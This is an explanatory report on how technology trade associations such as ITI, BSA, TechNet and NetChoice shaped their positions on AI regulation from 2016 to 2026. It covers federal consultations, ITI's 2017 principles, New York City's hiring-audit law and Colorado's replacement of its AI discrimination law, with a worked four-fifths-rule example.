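# How technology trade associations' positions on AI regulation changed, 2016 to 2026

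## Who the trade associations are and how to read their filings

A trade association is a group that companies join and fund to represent them before governments. Members of technology associations include chipmakers, cloud providers, online shops and AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta). The associations write to agencies and legislatures, testify at hearings, lobby governors and go to court. They have done this on AI since at least 2016, when the White House asked the public how government should prepare for the technology. They did more of it as governments moved from stating principles to proposing bills with fines. By 2026 they were fighting over outside audits of AI labs, whether federal law should override state law, and chip exports. Their opponents were usually groups that campaign on AI safety or civil rights, and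 occasionally one of their own members.

### The main bodies

Four of the associations described themselves in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which they filed in a federal appeals court to back Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. TechNet is a network of technology CEOs and other senior executives that lobbies in Washington and in the states. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents information companies, including AI developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents communications, technology and internet firms. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies at every level of the AI business, from chip designers to frontier labs, according to Flynn's *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026).

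BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents firms that sell software to other businesses, so it has a particular interest in how a law divides duties between developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them on people. BSA (2024) described its members as among the world's most innovative companies, a boast that ITI makes in nearly the same words. MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says* names Microsoft as a member.

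NetChoice's background is in e-commerce and online speech. Its *About Us* page credits the internet's growth to light-touch regulation, and the group often sues states over their internet laws. In a court declaration, its general counsel, Cleland (2026), listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Airbnb, Netflix and PayPal as members. CCIA often joins it in those lawsuits, and the two share several members. Apple belongs to CCIA but not NetChoice, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback*. Chamber of Progress calls itself a centre-left policy coalition and refers to "corporate partners", though Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) calls it a trade group and lists Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its members.

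Some associations are much broader. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which owns the CES trade show, claimed more than 1,300 member companies in its *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every size and sector, as well as local chambers and other associations, according to *U.S. Chamber's Association Committee of 100 Welcomes Seven New Members*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is narrower and speaks for chip companies. The main associations in Brussels are DigitalEurope, whose members are companies and national trade associations, and CCIA Europe, the European arm of CCIA, which says seven American chief executives started it in 1972.

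Interpreting a trade association's letters requires knowing which AI labs are members, and membership keeps changing. The most visible change came in September 2026, when, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, Anthropic quit ITI over three export-control bills. Among the labs, Google appears most often in the public record. TechNet lists Google's president of global affairs as a member of its executive council.

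| Association | AI labs on public record as members | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Google, OpenAI; Anthropic until September 2026 | Membership as of September 2026 | Axios |
| BSA | OpenAI | Joined 3 July 2024; still a member in mid-2026 | BSA, MLex |
| TechNet | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic joined in June 2024; OpenAI's announcement has no date; Google on the council in June 2026 | TechNet, TechNet, TechNet |
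| CCIA | Google, Meta | December 2025 | Biometric Update |
| NetChoice | Google, Meta | December 2025 | Biometric Update |
| Chamber of Progress | Google | August 2025 | Bloomberg Government |

A gap in the table does not prove that a lab isn't a member. In the court brief, for instance, SIIA says its members include AI model developers but doesn't name any. Anything BSA wrote about AI before July 2024 predates OpenAI's membership, and anything TechNet wrote before June 2024 predates Anthropic's.

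The overlap also makes it easy to count the same company several times. The network firm Cloudflare publishes a list of its memberships, which includes CCIA, BSA's European and Asian arm and several others. Senator Ted Cruz's office gathered endorsements for his AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes ITI, NetChoice, SIIA, TechNet and the US Chamber alongside Meta and Microsoft. Meta is a NetChoice member, so its support counts at least twice. Five associations signing the same letter is a sign of coordination, but weak evidence of how many separate companies care about the issue.

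Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and work out good practice for the most capable models. Confino (2023) described it in Fortune as a trade organisation, but its output is mostly technical, on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, whereas ITI or TechNet will ask a legislator to strike a particular clause. Still, good practice that labs write together can later become the benchmark in a law. Fagan, whom Confino interviewed at the launch, thought it was up to policymakers, not the organisation, to prevent undue influence.

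### How members who disagree reach one position

Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reports that growing companies join because they want help in Washington, including help fighting bills they dislike. The new members included the chip manufacturer TSMC and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. Those two have different concerns, as do an AI lab and a bank-software firm, but the association has to write one letter for all of them.

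Associations rarely publish how they settle on a position. Typically staff write a draft, send it to the members' policy people, and revise it until the objections stop or become tolerable. Suppose one member could live with mandatory audits and another thinks they would be ruinous. If the association opposes audits, the first member loses little, because it can still write its own letter in favour. If the association endorses them, the second member could leave and stop paying dues. So the common position tends to settle near what the members least willing to accept a rule can tolerate. Where even that is impossible, the association can file something general or nothing at all.

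That argument rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. The best test is Anthropic's exit from ITI. ITI had sent a letter asking the armed services committees of Congress to remove three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three bills. ITI's spokesperson told Axios that the letter reflected a "broad consensus position" of the membership, which also includes Nvidia, whose chips the controls cover.

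The outcome partly fits the theory, because the association sided with the companies that wanted fewer controls, and the company that wanted more had to leave. But it also shows that not every member holds a veto. ITI could have stayed silent to keep Anthropic as a member but wrote the letter anyway, so "consensus" here did not require unanimity. The episode does not show what Google or OpenAI thought of the bills. They may have agreed with the letter or been indifferent to it. This is also a single case of the kind that makes the news, while a compromise that kept every member would have gone unreported.

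Defenders of associations make two replies. The first is that bargaining within an association moderates its members. TechNet's AI policy agenda for 2026 shows some sign of this. In it, TechNet opposes mandatory outside audits, "shutdown" requirements and private lawsuits, but also asks that any transparency rules require developers to give deployers all the information they need to comply with the law. TechNet's members include both developers and deployers, and the request looks like a compromise between them, in which developers accepted a duty they might not have volunteered for. But outsiders see only the compromise and cannot tell how far anyone moved.

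The second reply, which is easier to check, is that associations supply technical detail that officials lack. In their court brief, TechNet and the three other associations explain that, under the federal procurement rules, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk applies to anything a contractor uses to perform a covered contract. Companies that had built Anthropic's model Claude into their products therefore had to work out whether to re-engineer them. A judge would struggle to learn that from Anthropic's own pleadings. The detail is useful but selective, because members pay an association to explain their own compliance problems, not the other side's.

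Not every association claims to work by consensus. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, a 2024 announcement opposing a California AI safety bill, states that the group's corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them. Chamber of Progress (2026) repeated the point when a campaign group criticised the industry in a report on technology lobbying. By this account, its staff decide its positions. Partners can still stop paying, which limits the staff's freedom, but a Chamber of Progress letter is weaker evidence of what Google thinks than the membership list would suggest.

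NetChoice attaches a similar warning to its own work. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) opposed a bill that requires annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. A footnote on the last page states that the views in it "do not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice members". The testimony is therefore evidence that NetChoice opposed the bill, but showing that Google or Meta opposed it would require a document from that company.

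### Kinds of filing

Which document an association files depends mostly on who is asking and how far along the process is. A comment letter answers an agency or legislature that has invited views. In July 2026, for example, NetChoice (2026) commented on a draft policy statement about accuracy in AI systems from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It asked the agency to distinguish model developers from deployers, protect companies that add safety guardrails in good faith, and advise Congress to write a national law. Comment letters tend to be the most informative filings because the drafter has time and a specific text to respond to.

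Trade associations give testimony to legislators, usually for a hearing on a bill or topic. It mixes arguments with specific requests, which are generally near the end.

In a coalition letter, several associations sign one text. In March 2026, CCIA, BSA, SIIA and TechNet sent the White House a joint letter about the Anthropic dispute (CCIA, 2026). ITI wrote its own letter, dated the same day, which objected to the designation without naming Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Joint letters are often short and general because every signatory has to accept every sentence.

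An association sends a veto request after a legislature has passed a bill and before the governor decides. Nobody can amend the text at that point, so the association can only ask the governor to sign or veto it. The request shows how strongly the group objects but not what changes it would have accepted, which readers have to look for in the earlier hearings. Chamber of Progress, for example, raised concerns about the California bill throughout the amendment process before asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

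An association's formal position on a bill can be support, support if amended, neutral, oppose unless amended, or oppose. An association that takes the "oppose unless amended" position promises to drop its opposition if lawmakers make the changes it names. In May 2024 TechNet took roughly this position on a federal privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, and urged a House committee to oppose it unless it was substantively changed. In June it joined a coalition letter asking for a single national standard in the bill.

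The labels are less reliable than the list of requested changes. An association that will drop its opposition if legislators delete a bill's central duty is in practice opposed. Conversely, Bos headed the Illinois testimony "opposition", but the closing paragraph offered a fallback of removing the audit provisions. A group that moves to neutral after winning its amendments has withdrawn an objection but has not endorsed the bill, although sponsors sometimes talk as if it had.

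### When two bodies agree

Almost everyone in these debates favours responsible AI, so a shared word like "thoughtful" is not evidence of a shared position. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said "We support thoughtful regulation". The post also said that no outside political group speaks for the company, though it was about campaign money, not trade associations. A week earlier, Bos had written that NetChoice supports "thoughtful approaches to artificial intelligence governance" in the second sentence of testimony asking legislators to reject a bill.

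A stricter test is to compare associations only on a named provision of a named proposal. They agree if they want the same outcome for that provision, even for different reasons, and disagree if they want different outcomes. Their filings have to address the same version of the text, because a group that opposed a bill in April may have got the changes it wanted by August. An association that doesn't mention the provision counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

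The test excludes even the similar positions that TechNet and Bos took on audits. TechNet calls it premature to mandate independent third-party audits of AI systems, and Bos asked Illinois to drop its audit requirement. But TechNet's statement is general, and it rests on the lack of technical standards for auditors, which might be in place by the time the Illinois audits start in 2028. Only a TechNet filing on the Illinois bill would show whether the two groups agreed on the Illinois requirement.

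Used this way, the test often gives different answers for the same pair. In April 2026, ITI and Anthropic both wanted the judges to throw out the supply-chain designation. By September, they took opposite positions on the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their exported AI chips, and Anthropic was no longer a member of ITI.

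## Voluntary principles and the case against early regulation, 2016 to 2020

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the government should prepare for AI. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered law, safety, jobs and research, and was not attached to a bill or draft rule. It gave respondents less than four weeks and limited responses to 2,000 words. OSTP received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials involved, released that September.

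### What the associations told the White House

The responses to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) include letters from at least four technology trade associations. SIIA and CCIA are still active in the AI debate. The Internet Association, which has since closed, represented almost 40 internet companies. The Application Developers Alliance represented nearly 200 companies and a large network of individual programmers. All four argued, for different reasons, that existing law could deal with AI.

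The developers' group was the bluntest, calling existing laws sufficient and warning that early rules would burden small firms most. As a cautionary example, it cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts automated decisions about individuals and had not yet taken effect.

The Internet Association noted that the head of the US Copyright Office had called computer authorship a major problem in 1966, and that the question was still open 50 years later. The association took this as evidence that there was no need to hurry, though it could equally show that officials had neglected the question. Its better example was the Federal Trade Commission, which had spent 20 years developing privacy rules case by case under one broad statute, and had applied them to mobile payments and connected devices as those appeared.

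CCIA said the most sensitive uses of AI were in fields such as finance, energy and transport, which already had rules and an expert agency to enforce them. It said the government should therefore bring those agencies and the companies together to apply the existing rules before considering new ones. If new rules proved necessary, they should be broad principles, with industry best practices and self-regulation filling in the detail. CCIA also opposed requiring a human in every automated decision, because humans are biased too.

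SIIA addressed the hardest case, discrimination. Under US civil-rights law, an employer's practice that falls more heavily on a protected group is illegal unless the employer can justify it as a business necessity and no less harmful alternative would do the same job. This disparate impact test applies to algorithms as well as to managers' decisions. SIIA's example was a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of the credit scores that car insurers use. The study found that the scores predicted insurance risk and were not simply a stand-in for race. Protected groups had lower scores and paid more, but the commission found no equally accurate model that did less harm. SIIA concluded that the scores would probably pass the test, but acknowledged that many people still thought them unfair. It considered this an old disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law, which AI had not changed. It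 saw no need for separate rules on AI discrimination and thought a universal audit requirement for statistical models "too broad".

This is a serious argument, but it has two gaps. Discrimination law covers only certain industries and contexts, as SIIA conceded. A disparate impact claim also requires somebody to notice the impact, and a rejected job applicant can't see how the algorithm scored everyone else. SIIA answered that regulators should hire more technical experts, but that helps only where a regulator investigates.

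The associations still favored government action in other areas. CCIA wanted more research funding, more visas for skilled immigrants, public datasets, and support abroad for copyright rules that let companies train AI on large amounts of text and images. SIIA wanted money for worker training.

Facebook told OSTP that it had commissioned a study from the consultancy Analysis Group, which put AI's global economic impact over ten years at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion. The Internet Association and CCIA gave the same range in their letters, but neither mentioned in the published text that Facebook had paid for the study.

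### Labs and advocates in 2016

Of the large companies that answered separately, Facebook was closest to the associations. It asked for a "light-touch regulatory approach" focused on outcomes rather than technologies. Google wrote mostly about research, openness and better data, and warned against one-size-fits-all solutions to bias and safety problems. Microsoft was more specific than any of the four associations. It listed best practices that needed research, including disclosure of failure rates, a way for people to challenge automated decisions, and staged testing and reporting for AI in safety-critical fields, similar to clinical trials for new drugs. It did not ask for laws requiring any of these practices.

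More surprisingly, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leading safety group, also recommended against "broad regulatory interventions". MIRI studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control, and it worried that such systems would pursue their programmed goals so effectively that they produced results nobody intended. But it argued that experts were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading and that the near-term benefits could be large. It was more worried about haste, since developers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety. It wanted the government to fund technical research and, in the long run, to encourage developers to cooperate.

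The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, asked that at least 5% of AI funding go to making systems safe, reliable and understandable. It also supported international agreements to restrict autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on fully autonomous ones. The four associations did not mention weapons.

Civil-rights and civil-liberties groups were more concerned about current uses of AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, pointed to systems that decide who gets a job interview or whom the police stop. It said independent review might be necessary to make sure such systems were fair, but its main request was that the government treat civil rights as a vital part of AI research. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) was optimistic about AI in its response, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial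 Intelligence* (2016), but urged the government to prepare quickly for AI's effects on jobs, education and policy.

In October the administration published its conclusions in a report by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), an interagency body. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the report recommended research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage them.

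### ITI's principles of October 2017

The industry had told the government that self-regulation would be enough, and it needed an example to cite. On 24 October 2017, ITI published its AI Policy Principles after a year of work among its member companies, which then included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

In the first part, members accepted responsibilities. In the central sentence, quoted by MacRumors (2017), the companies acknowledged a duty to build principles into their technology "beyond compliance with existing laws". *Ethical And Legal Aspects Of Development And Implementation Of Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists the headings as responsible design and deployment, safety and controllability, robust and representative data, interpretability, and liability. According to Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*, members would try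 to prevent "reasonably predictable misuse", test for harmful bias when they deployed systems, and look for a "reasonable accountability framework" for cases where a machine's decision replaces a human's. The last commitment left open who should pay when something goes wrong.

The second part addressed governments. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, ITI wanted them to fund long-term, high-risk research, strongly protect intellectual property, and tailor any regulation to the particular use of AI. It also asked them to look at the policy tools they already had and "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes". A third part promoted partnerships between companies, universities and governments, partly to retrain workers whose jobs AI might change or eliminate.

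ITI's president, Dean Garfield, told Axios that the reason for the exercise was that the industry had learned painful lessons from staying out of earlier debates about technology, and that public perception would affect its ability to innovate. Axios added that companies hoped to show they could police themselves and so help stave off regulation. Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* reported that IBM, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and NCR issued supporting statements.

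The reception was cooler outside the industry. Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* quoted Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, calling self-regulation "letting the fox guard the henhouse". He said that nothing happens to a company that departs from the group's principles, and that the public may see even less than it would with a government regulator. The wording of the principles supports his first point. A commitment that researchers and companies should "spend a great deal of time" on responsible design is hard to break, because nobody can say how much time is enough.

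When ITI wrote its principles, the biggest technology companies had already started the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for developing best practices. Many of its corporate members also belonged to ITI, but it had non-profit members too.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. The Asilomar principles overlap with ITI's on safety, transparency and human control, but they also cover catastrophic risks, which do not appear among ITI's headings, and include a call for developers to cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety to get ahead. Neither set was binding, so lab leaders could sign the Asilomar principles in January and their companies' trade association could publish a milder version in October without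 contradiction.

### Research and standards filings, 2018 to 2020

In September 2018 a federal programme that coordinates computing research invited comments on updating the government's 2016 plan for AI research. SIIA responded with *Comments on the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). ITI also responded, repeating almost word for word its 2017 sentence urging caution before new laws, even though the consultation was about research.

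ITI (2018) also asked for sustained research funding, including for work on the accountability, safety, fairness and privacy of AI systems, and pointed to spending plans in Canada, the EU and China. It asked governments to limit mandatory requirements, except possibly for public safety, and to favour voluntary standards and "self-attestation", in which a company declares that it meets a standard without an outside check. In an appendix, ITI added that standards should not replace the development or updating of national laws on AI.

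ITI did ask for one new law, a national privacy act. California had just passed its own, and ITI feared that other states would pass conflicting laws that would slow AI down. ITI was evidently less cautious about legislation when the alternative was a different law in every state.

The government published its updated research plan in June 2019. The plan kept most of the 2016 version and added one strategy, on expanding public-private partnerships, according to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020). Partnerships were at the top of ITI's list, but officials had received many other responses, so the addition is weak evidence that ITI in particular persuaded them.

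That same month ITI answered a consultation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. ITI (2019) argued that "the technology must first be allowed to develop" before anyone tried to standardise it. It accepted that industry already needed standards for basic concepts and management practices, and recommended that NIST work through the existing international committee on AI. But it said the government should not choose where companies developed standards, and should ignore talk of "winning the AI standards race". In July, ITI agreed in its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) that governments had an important role in supporting the process.

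Combined with the requests of 2016, this meant that the technology should develop first, industry should then agree on standards, and legislators should be cautious in the meantime. Each step is reasonable, since a rule that refers to a non-existent standard is hard to follow. But ITI did not say how much development would be enough, and AI is still developing. In 2026, TechNet made a version of the same argument when it objected to mandatory audits.

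The third recurring request, to regulate by risk, took longer to appear in its modern form. In 2016 CCIA referred to "the most sensitive applications", and in 2019 ITI asked the government to define which AI was "safety-critical" and give it more attention. ITI's global AI recommendations, apparently from March 2021, made the request explicitly. NIGP (2023), a public procurement body that keeps a copy, summarises them as asking governments to address specific harms and adopt a risk-based approach.

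By then the federal government had accepted much of the trade associations' position. In January 2020 the White House budget office issued draft guidance for agencies on regulating AI in the private sector, and finalised it that November. Agencies were to consider voluntary standards and other alternatives before writing new rules, weigh costs against benefits, and decide which risks were acceptable instead of trying to eliminate them all. The administration favoured deregulation in most areas, so it might well have written the same guidance without any letters from the associations.

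### How much the parties agreed

ITI and the Future of Life Institute both supported research funding. ITI's 2018 list of research topics would have suited the institute, but the institute wanted a guaranteed share of funding for safety, and ITI named no figure.

Associations and at least one safety group, MIRI, gave the same advice on regulation for different reasons. MIRI's case against broad rules rested largely on how little anybody knew in 2016, so it would weaken as the risks became clearer. The associations' main claim was that existing law already covered the harms, which better evidence about AI's capabilities does not by itself undermine. They also differed about how fast AI should advance. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute feared a race, while SIIA told the White House that the economy needed "more AI, not less" and ITI wanted the US to remain the global market leader.

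There was hardly anything binding to test these positions against, apart from the government's 2018 consultation on export controls for emerging technologies. The filings on principles, research and standards dealt with plans and voluntary measures. The clearest conflict was between SIIA and the Leadership Conference over outside checks on automated decisions, and even there one side said that review "may be necessary" and the other that audits needed more discussion. From 2019, bills on automated decisions gave the two groups specific text to argue over.

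## Rules against algorithmic discrimination in the United States

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats people differently because of a trait the law protects, such as race, sex, age or disability, or produces worse results for people with such a trait without a good reason. It can be unintentional. If an employer trains software on the CVs of past hires, most of whom were men, the software may learn to mark down CVs that mention a women's college. From 2019, legislators in Congress, New York City, Colorado and California tried to make companies check for such problems. Most trade associations said they agreed with the aim, but they fought over who should do the checking and what the people affected could do about the results.

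### A worked hiring example

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job. Software scores their CVs and passes 80 of the men and 25 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rate is 40% for men and 25% for women, a ratio of 0.625. Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign that a selection method may be harming a group. The software would have had to pass 32 women to reach that threshold.

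The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. A small firm that selects four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A large employer that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9, above the threshold, although a gap that size would almost never occur by chance in groups so large. Even a real gap can be lawful if the selection method passes the business-necessity test.

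A bias audit of the warehouse tool would record the figures above: the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates, the ratio and the dates of the data. An impact assessment, which is mostly prose, would record what the employer uses the tool for, what data the developer trained it on, how it was tested, its known weaknesses (perhaps it gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, which are more common among women), who can overrule it, and what the employer plans to do about the 0.625 ratio.

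An outsider can do the audit with a spreadsheet and no access to the software, so the audit can show that something is wrong without showing why. The company that built or uses the tool usually writes the impact assessment and keeps it private. It can write a long assessment without calculating the ratio, unless the law requires that calculation.

### What civil-rights groups asked for

In February 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and other groups published *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, which said only that independent review "may be necessary". The Leadership Conference took a firmer position in 2020, when it joined other groups in publishing *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*, which called for regular auditing, notice and explanation to applicants, and tools that measure only what the job requires.

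Supporters of these rules argue that a rejected applicant needs notice that software made the decision, because otherwise she can't challenge it. They say she also needs a way to correct the record the software used, which may be wrong, and a person to appeal to. They want someone other than the company to check the results by group, since no single applicant can do this and a company has little reason to look hard for problems in its own tool. They also want applicants to be able to sue, because government agencies are small and their priorities change with elections.

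The last point became more pressing in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which do not require proof of intent to discriminate. The order did not affect private lawsuits under the older civil-rights laws. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 with the support of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, is the fullest version of the groups' programme. It would require independent auditors to evaluate systems before and after companies put them to use, and it would allow individuals to sue. Congress has not passed it.

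TechNet takes the standard industry position in its 2026 agenda. It regards new duties in housing, health, employment and credit as duplication because laws in those areas already forbid discrimination, whatever tool a company uses. It thinks private lawsuits invite frivolous claims that strain businesses and courts. It also wants companies that have complied with the law to get a "rebuttable presumption of reasonable care" if bias occurs anyway, so the other side would have to prove carelessness.

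Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday, a large seller of human-resources software, in 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge let his claim go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The case supports both sides. It shows that existing law can reach a software vendor, as TechNet would expect, but it did so because an individual could sue, and TechNet doesn't want new AI laws to let individuals sue.

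### The federal bill and BSA's alternative

The Algorithmic Accountability Act was the first major federal bill on algorithmic discrimination. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in April 2019. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to write rules making large companies assess their high-risk decision systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and fix the problems they found. Companies would have had to consult outside auditors where reasonably possible, but could have kept the results private.

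No committee voted on the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025 without getting it passed, so the associations never had to say which clauses they would accept. TechNet's objection to duplicative duties seems to cover the bill, but it is a general statement and doesn't address the bill's text.

BSA made a more specific proposal in June 2021, when it published *Confronting Bias*, a voluntary framework for finding and reducing bias throughout an AI system's life, from design through development to use. At each stage, companies answer a list of questions and document their answers, for example on whether the training data represents the people the system will be used to assess. BSA proposed that companies organise this work through impact assessments.

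The framework also divided the work between developers and deployers in a way that depends on the product. A developer may sell the same finished model to every customer, let each customer retrain it on its own data, or build one from scratch for a single customer. Customers are responsible for more of the checking when they do more to shape the model.

In the warehouse example, the developer knows what data it used to train the software and how well the software performed in tests. The employer knows the job, the applicants and the cut-off score, so only the employer can calculate the 0.625 ratio, but it can't easily find out why the ratio is so low. Each therefore needs duties that fit what it knows, and the developer has to share information with the employer. But under this scheme each company can blame the other when something goes wrong, so the rules on sharing liability matter as much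 as the rules on paperwork.

In September 2023 BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI to run risk-management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments and certify publicly that they had done so. This was a change from 2016, when the associations held that existing law was enough. But the companies would assess themselves, which is not what the civil-rights groups meant by an audit.

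### New York City's audit law

New York City adopted the civil-rights groups' version, at least on paper. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has been independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that includes selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and must notify candidates in advance. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.625, as in our example, and keep using the tool.

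BSA told the city that independent audits were not feasible because auditing was too new a field, without agreed standards or professional oversight, The New York Times reported in May 2023. The city kept the audit requirement, but its final rules covered a tool only if the employer relied on the tool's score alone, gave the score more weight than any other factor, or used it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters considered the score alongside other factors could decide that the law didn't apply. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the newspaper that the law had been watered down.

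Enforcement began in July 2023, with poor results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition, but an outsider can't tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement.

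BSA was right that few common standards existed. But the low numbers are probably due more to the narrow definition and weak enforcement than to a shortage of auditors, because an employer that thinks it is exempt has no reason to hire an auditor.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado went further than any other state. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required annual impact assessments, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. These assessments were the main duty BSA had asked Congress to impose the year before. The law did not require independent audits, and only the attorney general could enforce it.

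Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to fix it before it took effect. In June 2024 he, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it. The law never came into force. Legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, after what Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, calls "significant industry criticism". xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, challenged the law in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Weiser said he would not enforce it while the new bill was pending.

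On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. Rodriguez, who sponsored both, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about over-regulation, including the Trump administration's campaign to override state AI laws, and to a bipartisan committee that recommended the changes.

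The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It drops the annual impact assessments as well. The remaining duties are in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the text as signed:

- A developer must give deployers a description of the tool's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, the tool's limitations, and instructions for use and human review.
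- A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice will do. If the decision goes against someone, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role.
- That person can ask to correct wrong personal data, and can ask for a human to review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must generally allow 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff.

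Under the law, the warehouse applicant learns that software scored her and may get a person to look again. But it doesn't require the employer or the developer to calculate the ratio of 0.625, which is the evidence that the tool disadvantages women. To find that ratio, somebody would have to sue under older discrimination law or persuade the attorney general to investigate.

The liability provisions gave civil-rights groups some of what they wanted. The text confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide fault between them in proportion to their responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party are void, except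 where a developer's customer misused the tool.

### Who supported the rewrite, and the fight over its rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no speakers against the bill at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported it. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, two labour groups and the Data & Society Research Institute wanted amendments, though the Chamber presumably wanted different ones from the others. The committee approved the bill 5–0.

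The ACLU more likely supported the new law because the choice was between a weaker law and possibly none than because it considered the new law as good as the old one. The old law was already blocked in court and had lost its own sponsor's confidence.

The US Chamber of Commerce then turned to the attorney general's draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked that no duty apply until at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. It also objected to the draft test of when a tool "materially influences" a decision and so falls under the law. The draft presumes this if the tool's output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome matched it. The Chamber pointed out that the presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same answer independently.

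That is a fair point about accurate tools, whose output will usually match a careful reviewer's decision. But the company has the evidence and can use it to rebut the presumption. If applicants had to prove that the reviewer had merely agreed with the software, few could.

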